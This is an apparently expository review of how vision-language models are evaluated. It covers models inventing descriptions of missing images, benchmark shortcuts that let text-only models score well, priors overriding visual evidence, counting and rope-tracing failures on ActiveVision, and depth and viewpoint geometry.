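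All the models tested, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. With no image provided, Gemini 3 Pro reported that a Texas licence plate read "BYR 3342" and that a crowd contained ninety-eight people. When asked about a microscope slide that was also missing, GPT-5 reported kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle.

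Mirages became more common when the prompt told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, an instruction that test designers often use. Most of the models then produced mirages for 90% to 100% of the questions. The companies' chat apps detected the missing image more often than the programming interfaces the team used for its measurements. But when the team added the line "Number of attachments: 1", the apps produced mirages at similar rates.

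The 60% figure may be somewhat too high, because GPT-5 judged the answers only on whether they mentioned a missing image or expressed doubt. Every other answer counted as a mirage, even one that gave general knowledge and described no picture. But Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) reported similar rates in *Detect Before You Leap*, from 57.3% to 75.0% for 14 VLMs on 19,004 examples, which included blank and unrelated images. Further training can teach a model to decline such questions, as *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes.

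When medical images are missing, the findings that models invent lean towards disease. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose a chest X-ray, a brain scan, an ECG, a tissue slide and an image of a skin mole, 200 times each, without attaching any image. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but diagnoses of disease together outnumbered it, and they included heart attacks and melanoma, which need urgent treatment. The prompt said that one image was attached and asked for a final diagnosis, which pushed the model towards finding something wrong. A failed upload in a clinic's software could produce a similar prompt.

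### How much of a score survives without images

The team then ran four models on six widely used tests, three general and three medical, with and without the images. Without the images, the models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy, about the same share as the question-only program of 2016. The share on individual tests ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical tests towards the top.

This ratio makes models look blinder than they are, because it includes lucky guesses. Suppose a model scores 60% with images and 45% without them on a test with four options. The ratio is 45/60 = 75%. But guessing alone would give 25%, so a fairer measure subtracts the chance level from both scores:

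$$\frac{a_{\text{without}} - c}{a_{\text{with}} - c} = \frac{45 - 25}{60 - 25} = 57\%$$

Here $a$ is accuracy and $c$ is the chance level. The distortion is larger on yes/no tests such as VQA-RAD, one of the six. A model that scored 75% with images and guessed at random without them would get a ratio of 67%, even though it had lost all of its above-chance accuracy.

The paper gives enough counts to redo the calculation for three of the tests. Random guessing would score 20% on MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (medical exams), which have five answer options, and 25% on MMMU-Pro (academic subjects), which has four.

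| Test | Model | With images | Without | Plain ratio | Ratio above chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |

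After the correction, between a quarter and somewhat more than half of the skill remains. That is still a lot for tests of visual understanding, but well below the headline figure. The counts also conflict with one of the paper's stronger claims, that every model scored more without images than it gained with them. Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% on MicroVQA without images and gained 36.7 points with them, and on MedXpertQA-MM it scored 37.9% and gained 39.9 points. The counts may come from a separate run.

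Even the corrected ratio measures only how many questions a model *can* answer without the image. Someone who could guess that a banana is yellow may still look at the banana before answering. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that a model's output alone doesn't show whether an answer came from the image, so researchers have to infer this by comparing the model's answers with and without the image.

### Where the correct guesses come from

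Some of the guesses probably come from memory of the test. Without images, Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM when the prompt named the test, which suggests that material from these public tests was in its training data. The prompts in the main experiment also named the test, at least for the three medical tests and the two versions of MMMU.

GPT-5.1's accuracy fell on all three tests in the table when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and that it should take its best guess. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse with this warning in 23 of 30 subjects and better in five. They infer that the model works differently when it behaves as if an image exists, and that it then picks up hidden patterns in the questions. They acknowledge that they haven't observed such a mechanism, and the warning could have lowered accuracy in some other way. Either way, a test designer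 who looks for guessable questions by asking a model to guess will miss some of them.

In a separate experiment, the team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a language model that can't process images, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray test. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading VLMs in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned from the training questions which answers tend to go with which wordings. A model can therefore get a very high score on ReXVQA without any information from the X-ray.

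### Cleaning up a test

Asadi and colleagues propose a remedy called B-Clean. It tests every model in a comparison without showing it the images, deletes every question that at least one model got right, and compares the models on the remaining questions. For GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, it deleted 74% to 77% of the questions in each of the three tests.

Lucky guesses would account for much of that. If three models guess independently on a five-option question, the probability that at least one is right is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, so the method would delete about half of a test that had no shortcuts. The remaining questions are also skewed, because those that all three models get wrong without the image will often be ones where the obvious answer is wrong. That may be why GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4% on the rest of MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from guessing. The team recommends using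 the cleaned scores only to compare the models that took part in the cleaning.

Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.8% with images on the cleaned version of MMMU-Pro, compared with 81.0% on the full test. None of the three models had answered any of the cleaned version's questions correctly without images, so the images clearly helped.

*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including newer ones, on 960 questions from ten tests, with and without the images. Each question was reduced to two options, so guessing would score 50%. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 93.5% with images and 55.2% without, and GPT-6 Luna scored 88.4% and 54.3%. Without images, they kept only 12% and 11% of their margins above chance, while the older GPT-4.1 kept 26%, with scores of 87.0% and 59.6%. The two newer models kept 59% and 61% of their raw scores, but those ratios include the 50% expected from guessing.

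However, newer models don't necessarily guess less. How much a model can answer without the image seems to depend at least as much on the test as on the model. Some of the ten tests, such as MMVP, use pairs of similar images with different answers, which makes it hard to guess from the question alone.

### Patterns in spatial tests

A no-image test shows how well a model can already guess, but not how well it could guess after learning the test's own patterns. This matters for spatial tests because designers often generate the questions from templates. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) developed an audit for this in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*. They split a test's questions into five parts, fine-tuned a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions and answers from four, and scored it on the fifth. They repeated this until each part had been held out once. Any gain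 over the model's score before training shows what it learned from the text.

| Test | Before training | After training | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VSI-Bench (videos of rooms) | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench (mostly spatial questions) | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar (chosen to require images) | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| Video-MME (general video questions) | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
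| MMMU (academic subjects) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The patterns are easy to find. In VSI-Bench, the answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2". In CV-Bench's depth questions, books are the nearer object in 60 of 64 cases, and bookcases in none of 42. VSI-Bench also asks for the sizes of objects. Some objects, such as dishwashers, are nearly all the same size, so a model can do well by learning the average for each kind of object.

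MMMU has a different weakness. Qwen2-7B barely improved after training on its questions, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, so GPT-4o's correct guesses must come mostly from general knowledge. A no-image test without training also misses differences between benchmarks that the audit detects. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored about the same on MMStar (24.2) as on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions (25.5), but it then gained only 5.4 points on MMStar, compared with 13.6 on VSI-Bench.

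The audit is limited as evidence about real models, which don't normally train on a test's answers, but developers do train on questions from the same templates. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on 10,000 such questions about other rooms. Its VSI-Bench score rose from 36.7 to 57.1 with the videos and from 25.9 to 44.7 without them. The advantage from seeing the videos grew by only 1.6 points, while the score with them rose by 20.4. A large gain on VSI-Bench after this kind of training is weak evidence of better spatial reasoning unless the developers also report the score without video.

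Brown and colleagues also released VSI-Bench-Debiased, a reduced version that leaves out the 54% of questions whose answers were easiest to predict from answer statistics. On this version, the fine-tuned model scored 48.7 with video and 32.0 without. Video therefore added 16.7 points, compared with 12.4 on the full test and 12.4 when the same number of questions was removed at random. The increase was large for only two of the seven models they tried. The reduced version also has a different mix of questions, since it drops 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones.

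Similar shortcuts exist in other spatial tests. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* describes models that, without images, give the same answer every time and score points because that answer is often correct. Cui and colleagues used CV-Bench in their left-right experiments, but shortcuts like these can't explain their results, because they kept the text of each question the same and measured how answers changed when the position code changed.

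### How little of the image is enough

All these tests remove the whole image, whereas Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) removed parts of it in *Seeing without Looking*. Their main test was POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object is in the picture. When they deleted 75% of the visual tokens at random, LLaVA-1.5-7B and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL lost only about 3 points. Two larger models showed no steady decline, and both did slightly better with a quarter of the tokens missing.

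Every model fell to near chance without any image, so the models do use it. More likely, the tokens are redundant for this task. If an object covers 20 tokens, the probability that random deletion removes all of them is about 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, so some trace of the object nearly always remains. For an object that covers two tokens, the probability is 56%. Lan and colleagues also note that the vision encoder has mixed information between patches before the deletion, so even tokens from outside the object can carry signs of it. The result therefore provides little evidence about small details or exact positions.

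The effect of blocking visual tokens also depends on when they are blocked. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) stopped a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL from reading the visual tokens at different stages. When the model answered directly, its accuracy fell if the block came while it processed the question, but not if it came during the answer, because by then the model had already extracted the visual information it needed. When the model reasoned in writing first, its accuracy fell if the block came early in the reasoning.

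Lan and colleagues' other experiments give stronger evidence of guessing, because they removed the object in question. They used only pictures that contained the object, so the correct answer was originally "yes". After they blacked out the object along its exact outline, the largest Qwen3-VL model still answered "yes" 90% of the time, down from 96%. A dog-shaped black patch is still a fair clue that there was a dog. With a black rectangle, which also hides the shape, the figure was 74%.

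The team then used an image generator to replace the object with an unrelated one, so that the correct answer became "no". Six models still answered "yes" for 27% to 63% of the pictures, apparently because the rest of the scene suggested the missing object, as a baseball field suggests a glove. This kind of guessing uses the wrong part of the image, so a no-image test wouldn't detect it.

The models were also poor at detecting that the image was missing. When the team added the option "unknown" and removed the image, six of seven models almost never chose it. The largest Qwen3-VL model chose "unknown" for 81% of images that were mostly noise, but never when there was no image.

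### When the picture contradicts the expectation

The most direct way to test whether a model answers from the image is to show it something familiar with a detail changed. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang et al., 2025) used images of three-legged birds, five-legged mammals, Adidas shoes with four stripes, and flags and chessboards with the wrong number of stars or rows. The questions were neutral, such as how many legs the animal has. The paper also included optical illusions altered so that the textbook answer was wrong, and grids in which one cell broke the pattern.

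Five leading models of early 2025, among them Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about a set of unaltered subjects correctly. On the main test their average was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers were the ones that fitted the expectation. The average hides large differences:

| What the pictures show | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Animals with an extra leg | 2.12% |
| Game boards with an extra or missing row or column | 2.26% |
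| Altered logos | 6.13% |
| Altered flags | 9.25% |
| Grids with one odd cell | 22.44% |
| Chess positions with a missing or replaced piece | 26.25% |
| Optical illusions, original and altered | 50.87% |

The questions about illusions are yes/no, so a score of 50.87% is about what guessing would give. Without those questions, the average is only 11.4%. In a small survey, people given limited time scored between about 45% and 96%, so some of the pictures are hard for people too.

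Two findings suggest that expectation plays a large part in these errors, although VLMs' general difficulty with counting could also produce them. First, most of the wrong answers were the usual number. Second, when Vo and colleagues removed the background, accuracy rose to 38.14% and the share of expected answers fell to 35.12%. A row of stripes alone apparently prompts the answer "three" less strongly than a whole Adidas shoe does.

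The same figures show that bad counting also contributes. Answers that were neither correct nor expected rose from 7% of the total with the background to 27% without it, as the models often replaced the usual number with another wrong one.

The expectation can also come from the image itself. The team made up the patterned grids for the test, so the models couldn't have learned about them from text, yet more than half of the wrong counts matched what the surrounding cells implied. For the animals, the encoder seems to have supplied the necessary information, because a linear probe on its vectors scored 95.26% on leg counting. This fits the argument that the readout is at fault, with the same reservation about what a probe can show. Asking the models to double-check, or to rely only on the image, helped very little.

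Newer models have replaced all five, and the team found similar errors in GPT-5 and Grok 4. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), most wrong answers about altered images still matched the expectation. Showing the original next to the altered version partly helped many of the models.

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images* that small open models often recognise the evidence in an image and then override it. In one example, the image shows women playing soccer and men playing volleyball on a beach, and a model may complete the caption "Some women are playing __ on the beach" with "volleyball". When Gemma 3 4B kept the wrong answer it had given without the image, it still correctly answered 92.9% of questions such as "Is soccer being played in the image?", for which the right answer was always "yes". It scored only 16.1% on questions such as "Are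 the women playing volleyball?", for which the right answer was "no". A model that says "yes" to nearly everything would produce much the same pattern, so these figures are weak evidence that Gemma recognised the scene.

### What decides between the image and the prior

In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) measured the conflict more directly. They used pictures such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of the expected parrot. They counted a picture only if the model chose the expected answer without the image. They then showed the model the image and compared the probabilities it gave to "eagle" and "parrot".

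Eleven open models favored the answer supported by the image in 64% to 82% of cases, more often than Vo and colleagues' results would suggest. One likely reason is that the contradiction here is a whole object, while in Vo and colleagues' pictures it may be a single stripe. When Vankadaru and DuTell shrank the contradicting object to half its size, the preference for the image's answer weakened in all four models they tried.

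They described the outcome with a simple formula:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{image wins})}{1 - P(\text{image wins})} = a \log \tau - b\,\pi + c$$

Here $\tau$ is the clarity of the image, varied with blur and noise, and $\pi$ is the prior, meaning how strongly the model prefers the expected answer without an image. The weights $a$ and $b$ were reliably above zero in ten of the eleven models, so both clarity and the prior matter. Their effects are roughly additive. In seven of the fits, strong blur lowered the rate at which the model answered from the image by 20 to 48 points, whether the prior was weak or strong. But the formula explains only 3% to 10% of the variation between cases, so it can't predict whether a model will answer from a particular image.

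The evidence for the image's answer comes mainly from the contradicting object. Turning the eagle grey weakened the preference for that answer, while turning an equally large area elsewhere grey had almost no effect. In a short check, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon gave the image's answer 83% to 91% of the time when shown a crop around the object, and 30% to 51% of the time when shown a random crop of the same size.

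Cropping to the object doesn't correct the errors, though. In seven of nine open models, answers followed the image less often after cropping than with the full picture, by 4.5 to 13.4 points. This seems to conflict with Vo and colleagues' finding that removing the background more than doubled accuracy, but the tasks may differ in how much context they need. Seeing the rest of the scene can make an eagle easier to identify, whereas counting the stripes on a shoe doesn't require seeing the rest of the shoe.

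Changes inside the model helped only somewhat more. Vankadaru and DuTell found a small set of components that carry the image's evidence into the answer. Switching them off made the model revert to the expected answer in some of the cases where it had answered from the image. Strengthening them corrected only 12% to 33% of the cases where the model had given the expected answer despite the image.

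## Counting, tracing and comparing

Expectations from training can't explain every error. Training gives a model no expectation about where a particular tangled rope ends, so the answer has to come from the image. Even people need to look more than once to answer questions like this.

### Why one look is not enough

People can take in a few objects at a glance. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024) puts the limit somewhere between four and six, based on earlier studies. Beyond that, people count one by one to get an exact number. They follow a curve by moving their gaze along it, and they compare two irregular outlines by looking back and forth, because they can't remember a whole outline accurately. In all three tasks, what they have just seen determines where they look next.

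A VLM normally encodes the image only once. Its attention can still shift among the visual tokens as it writes out its reasoning, and Osaka and colleagues' blocking experiment suggests that models go back to these tokens early in their reasoning. But going back to a token adds no detail to it, whereas a person who looks straight at a crossing sees it more sharply.

A description in words can't replace the image. Twenty dots scattered over a picture form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, each with its own distance and direction, and "a cluster of dots at the top left" leaves out nearly all of this information. A model that describes the picture once and then reasons from the description therefore lacks the spatial details required for the task.

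### Overlapping shapes and mixed-up features

Researchers noticed the problem in very simple drawings. BlindTest, the test in *Vision language models are blind*, dates from 2024 and has seven tasks made of lines, circles and other basic shapes. These are the scores of the four commercial models in the main comparison, with the two versions of one task listed separately:

| Question | Guessing | Average of four models | Best overall model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
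| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do two circles touch or overlap? | 50.0% | 86.7% | 90.8% |
| Which letter of a word has a circle around it? | 5.8% | 79.4% | 87.9% |
| How many squares are nested in each other? | 25.0% | 75.0% | 92.1% |
| How often do two lines cross? | 33.3% | 56.8% | 75.4% |
| How many coloured paths join two stations? | 33.3% | 48.9% | 58.2% |
| How many rows and columns does a grid have? | 4.6% | 47.4% | 74.3% |
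| How many overlapping circles are there? | 20.0% | 39.4% | 66.5% |
| How many overlapping pentagons are there? | 20.0% | 31.0% | 77.7% |

The models averaged 58.07% over all tasks. The paper gives an expected human score of 100% but doesn't report a measured one. The models could count circles that were far apart, and most improved when the shapes had more space between them. Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, gained 63 points on the overlapping circles. The two reasoning models in the study did no better than the ordinary ones.

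Campbell and colleagues proposed an explanation from cognitive science, the binding problem. To describe a scene with a red square and a blue circle, a system has to represent which colour belongs to which shape, as well as the colours and shapes themselves. People do this by attending to one object at a time. When they have to answer too quickly for that, they sometimes report a red circle that isn't there.

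The team tested the idea on GPT-4o and other models of the time with a search task. When the target was the only green object among red ones, the models found it every time, even among 50 others. When the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, so that no single feature set it apart, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell steeply as the team added more. In a counting task, accuracy was very high with up to five objects and dropped sharply starting at six. The models counted best when every object had its own colour and shape.

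A third experiment directly measured the risk of mixing up objects' features. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a "feature triplet", because one pair shares a colour and another pair shares a shape. A model that assigns these features to the wrong objects may report a yellow X. Models made the most errors when describing the scenes with the most triplets. This supports the binding account, but models could produce much the same pattern if they lost track of which similar objects they had already listed.

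Later work looked for the mechanism behind binding errors. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that VLMs use a kind of index based on an object's position to keep its features together, and traced binding errors to failures of that index. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) introduces a way to measure how much information a vision encoder contains about which features belong to which object.

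The account explains less about tasks involving a tangled rope, which has few features to mix up. Also, if the account is right, a model that reasons step by step should do much better, because it could deal with one object at a time. But in a 2026 test designed to require looking at the image repeatedly, more reasoning helped very little.

### ActiveVision

Zhang, Tao and colleagues published that test, ActiveVision, in *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026). They treat repeated looking, which they call active observation, as a separate ability and test it with 17 tasks in three families. The table shows how many items GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 solved, and the average for three people.

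| Family | Examples | GPT-5.5 | Claude Fable 5 | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scanning (5 tasks) | Count the closed loops in a tangle, or the separate fields in an aerial view | 3 of 25 | 2 of 25 | 23.7 of 25 |
| Following (5 tasks) | List the labels along a rope, or find the two openings that a maze path connects | 1 of 25 | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Comparing (7 tasks) | Count the exact copies of an outline, or find the differences between two panels | 5 of 35 | 1 of 35 | 33 of 35 |

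For each item, a program draws a plain diagram, called a scaffold, from random curves and positions. Because the program places every line, the right answer is known. An image generator, GPT-image-2, then turns the scaffold into a realistic picture, with instructions to keep all positions, counts, labels and connections. For instance, tangled loops become ropes on driftwood, and chains of arrows become stones linked by footprints. The models receive only the finished picture.

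The *Active Vision Benchmark* design notes, released with the ActiveVision test, list shortcuts that every task has to block. One is describing the image once and then reasoning from that description. Another is guessing where a path ends from its general direction, which the designers counter with decoys and detours. They also spread the correct answers evenly over a wide range so that guessing common answers doesn't work.

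GPT-5.5 solved 9 of the 85 items (10.6%), the best result of the six models, but scored zero on 11 of the 17 tasks. Claude Fable 5 solved three (3.5%). The three people averaged 96.1% and took about half a minute per item. When GPT-5.5 answered without reasoning, it solved two items with the images and two without them.

Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from none to the maximum increased the cost per item almost a hundredfold and added seven correct answers. Spending 31 times as much on Fable 5 brought no improvement. On two tasks that require identifying which panels differ, GPT-5.5 missed 73% of the real differences with no reasoning and all of them at medium effort and above, where it answered "none" on nearly every item.

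### Following a rope

In one task, the picture shows a rope that starts at a green "S" and crosses itself repeatedly, with labelled points along its length. The model has to list the labels in the order the rope passes them.

Suppose the correct order of labels along a rope is K, D, M, A, T, F. Just after K, the rope passes under another stretch of itself, and T lies close by on that upper stretch. A person follows the strand through the crossing and reaches D. A model that switches strands there continues with T, and the rest of its answer is likely to be wrong too. A model that doesn't trace the rope at all may list the labels in a plausible order from the start to the far end.

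Zhang and colleagues looked at where such lists first go wrong in three tasks of this kind. Their 18 runs used different models and levels of effort, and each covered five items per task, for a total of 270 attempts. Most attempts had failed by the first or second step, and none was right to the end. If every path had only six steps, the shortest length in the test, a model that got each step right half the time would complete 1 in 64, or about four of the 270.

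In *TraversalBench*, Petrova and Chen (2026) had models follow drawn paths through labelled points and found that the models tend to read from left to right. This tendency would make them list the points incorrectly whenever a path doubles back.

Counting errors were more gradual. On the eight counting tasks, the models undercounted, and they missed a larger share of the objects when there were more to count.

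### Writing code instead of looking

Zhang and colleagues also gave the task to coding agents, models that can write programs, run them and inspect the results. The agents based on Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.6%, 37.6% and 24.7% of the items, respectively. They did best on the comparing tasks, where a program can cut out the template and measure how well it fits elsewhere. Following remained hard, and the agents solved 10, 1 and 3 of 25 items, respectively. No agent correctly counted the loops in any tangle.

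Code often fails here because realistic textures confuse it. In one item, the agent had to count the enclosed regions in a network of strands joined by beads, laid out on cobblestones. For a connected network drawn without crossings, there is a simple formula:

$$\text{regions} = \text{strands} - \text{beads} + 1$$

The picture contained 77 strands and 68 beads, so the answer was 77 − 68 + 1 = 10. The agent separated the network from the background by colour, but the cracks between the stones caused errors. It applied the correct formula to the wrong counts, 67 strands and 56 beads, and answered 67 − 56 + 1 = 12.

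The agents also failed to notice such mistakes. In a maze, one agent's program mistook a shadowed hedge for a corridor and drew a path through it. A person would probably have seen the mistake at once, but the agent looked at the drawing, reported that the path never crossed a hedge and gave the wrong answer.

About half of the agents' tool calls involved images and the other half code. Their higher scores may therefore come partly from looking again at crops and enlargements, so they don't measure what code alone contributes. The agents also took 12 to 15 minutes and cost $2.74 to $7.63 per item.

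### Weighing the design

Five items per task are too few to estimate a model's accuracy on any single task with much precision. A model that could solve 30% of all mazes would still fail five out of five about one time in six. The totals are more informative, but their margins of error are wide. For GPT-5.5's 9 out of 85, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 19%, and for Fable 5's 3 out of 85, from about 1% to 10%. The models' ranking is uncertain, but the gap between the models and the people is far too large to be chance.

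Exact-match scoring makes models look worse than they might be in practice. A count of 19 instead of 20 scores zero, and so does a list with one label out of place. A model that was right 90% of the time at each step would complete only 53% of six-step paths (0.9⁶). But near misses can't explain the path-following results, because the models usually went wrong at the start.

The image generator could have added or removed a crossing, which would make the stored answer wrong. This can't have happened often, since people looking at the finished pictures gave the stored answer 96.1% of the time. It's less clear how much of the difficulty comes from the realistic textures, because the models were never given the plain scaffolds.

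The bigger problem is that the low scores may have causes other than a lack of repeated looking. A model that fails at the first step of a path has hardly needed to look twice. It may have failed to find the start, or its visual tokens may have been too coarse to separate two strands at a crossing, as with the stripes on the shoe in *ResVision*.

A training result also suggests that encoding the image once isn't always the obstacle. *Visual Marking as a Native Reasoning Capability for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) describes an existing test in which a model must say whether one of two or three lines joins two boxes. A model with ordinary fine-tuning reached 96.9%, but 206 of the 210 test images had the same boxes and connections as a training image. When the test images had new connections, a fine-tuned model still scored 95.4%. VLMs can therefore learn simple tracing, though this may not extend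 to harder cases such as a rope with dozens of bends.

The ActiveVision scores also don't measure how well these models count or compare in general. On PerceptionBench, which tests single skills with short questions, GPT-5.5 scored 55.8% on counting and 65.6% on comparison, according to *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (2026). Fable 5 scored 52.9% and 56.1%.

### Newer models

All six models in the ActiveVision study now have successors, and other tests suggest that some of the successors are much better at following lines. In *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 2,876 questions that three people had each answered correctly, and removed those that were easy for models. They count a question as solved if a model answers it correctly in at least one of three tries.

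| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Qwen3.8-Max |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Following lines | 28.0% | 84.0% | 80.0% |
| Recognising contours | 24.6% | 68.9% | 54.1% |
| Counting | 10.7% | 27.5% | 22.9% |

Line following improved quickly between GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Judging by the percentages, only 25 questions tested this skill, but a rise from 7 to 21 correct answers is still large. A model's accuracy on a single try must be lower than the table shows unless it gets the same questions right every time. For GPT-6 Astra, listed at 84%, single-try accuracy could be anywhere from 28% to 84%.

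Models can still make mistakes when tracing paths in real pictures. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) includes a question about which side a traveller entered a painted landscape from. The path leads back to the bottom edge, but Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash all chose the lower left on each of their three tries. Elorian chose this example to show a failure, and the models' answer is close to the correct one.

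Counting is harder to judge because the results differ so much. In *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 82.7% on counting and people scored 94.0%. On telling apart fine visual details, GPT-6 Astra scored 86.1% and people scored 96.5%. The tests included BlindTest, but the paper combines results by skill and gives no separate BlindTest score for any newer model.

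The same model scored 82.7% on one set of counting questions and 27.5% on another, even with three tries on the second. Much of the difference probably comes from selection, since Su and colleagues kept the questions that models tend to get wrong. One question shows 106 rings of the same colour, and GPT-6 Astra answered 56, 78 and 121 on its three tries. In their written reasoning on this question, the models tied counts to coordinates, which looks like careful measurement but led to a different total almost every time.

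*PhysCount* (2026) tests whether models count physical objects or only their appearances in the image. It found little sign of progress from one model generation to the next. GPT-6 Astra scored 20.77 out of 100 and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 21.73, while people averaged 97.10. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored highest among the leading commercial models compared, with 36.45. GPT-6 Astra's counts were off by two to three on average, depending on the kind of question.

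Tools help with counting. Rasheed and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra did better when it first pointed to each object and then counted the points, which added little overhead. But more inspection doesn't always lead to better answers. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), models can run code and inspect scientific images before they answer. Gemini 4 Carbon came first, answering 103 of 161 questions (64%) correctly on all three tries. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per question as GPT-6.1 Sol and scored 60%, only one percentage point higher.

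## Depth, multiple views and imagined viewpoints

Unlike tracing a tangled rope in a picture, answering questions about depth or other viewpoints requires information that a photograph leaves out. A model has to infer how far away things are, combine several photographs into one layout, or work out how that layout would look from a place where nobody took a picture.

### Depth from a single image

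Height in the picture is a reliable cue to depth only in some cases, and the geometry shows which. Suppose a camera points straight ahead and a point lies a height $h$ below it, at a distance $Z$. The point then appears below the horizon by

$$y = \frac{f\,h}{Z}$$

pixels, where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. Take a camera 1.5 metres above the floor with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. A shoe on the floor 3 metres away appears 500 pixels below the horizon, and a bag on the floor 6 metres away appears 250 pixels below it. Among things that stand on the same floor, higher in the picture does mean farther away.

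The shortcut fails when things are at different heights. A mug 2 metres away, on a table 0.75 metres high, appears 375 pixels below the horizon, which is higher in the picture than the shoe, even though the mug is nearer. The rule reverses for things above the camera. If two lamps hang a metre above the camera's height, the one 2 metres away appears 500 pixels above the horizon and the one 5 metres away only 200. A test that shows only things on the ground can't distinguish a model that estimates depth from one that compares heights in the picture.

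The formula also shows why a model can order two distances more easily than it can estimate them. The bag is twice as far away as the shoe because 500/250 = 2, whatever the camera height and focal length. To work out that the shoe is 3 metres away and the bag 6 metres, a model must be given those two values or estimate them.

*Reconstruction as Spatial Evaluation* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on depth order and depth in metres as part of ReconSpatial, a benchmark built from several photographs of each scene. All 18 did worse on depth in metres. GPT-6 Astra scored 89.1% on depth order and 53.6% on depth in metres, and Claude Opus 5 scored 74.6% and 29.6%. The depth-order percentages imply only about 55 questions, so small differences between models on that task mean little.

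### A change of viewpoint in coordinates

The geometry of a viewpoint change is simple enough to do by hand. Let the first number in each pair be metres east and the second metres north. A camera at (0, 0) faces north, a window is at (−1, 2), and a person at (0, 3) faces the camera, which means facing south. For a viewer at position $p$ who faces along the unit vector $d = (d_x, d_y)$, the direction to the right is $r = (d_y, -d_x)$, and an object at $o$ lies at

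$$\text{ahead} = (o - p)\cdot d, \qquad \text{right} = (o - p)\cdot r$$

For the camera, $d$ = (0, 1) and $r$ = (1, 0), so the window is 2 metres ahead and −1 metre to the right, or 1 metre to the left. For the person, $o - p$ = (−1, −1), $d$ = (0, −1) and $r$ = (−1, 0), so the window is 1 metre ahead and 1 metre to the right.

The calculation requires both shifting to the person's position and turning to the person's heading. A model that made the shift but kept a north heading would put the window behind the person and to the left. A model could also learn to swap left and right whenever somebody faces the camera. Swapping gives the right answer here, but it would give the wrong side if the person turned to face west, because the window would then be ahead and to the left.

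A model can combine photographs by running the same arithmetic backwards. Suppose a second photograph, taken facing south from where the person stands, shows a window 1 metre ahead and 1 metre to the right. The window's position is (0, 3) + (0, −1) + (−1, 0) = (−1, 2), so it is the same window as in the first photograph. If the model wrongly assumes that the second camera also faces north, it gets (0, 3) + (0, 1) + (1, 0) = (1, 4) and counts one window as two.

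### What the common tests ask

Four benchmarks come up often in this field. *SpaceCast-Bench* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) summarises what each one tests, and *Internalizing Multi-View Geometry for Spatial Intelligence* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives details of the last two.

| Benchmark | What the model sees | What the questions ask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VSI-Bench | Video filmed by someone moving through rooms | How the room is arranged, and sizes and distances |
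| MMSI-Bench | Several images, with questions prepared by people | Positions, attributes, and problems that take several steps |
| MindCube | A few views of one place | What lies in some direction from a pictured or imagined viewpoint |
| ViewSpatial-Bench | Scenes, some with a person whose viewpoint matters | Spatial relations from the camera's or the person's viewpoint |

VSI-Bench is the benchmark on which a text-only model improved so much after learning from the questions and answers.

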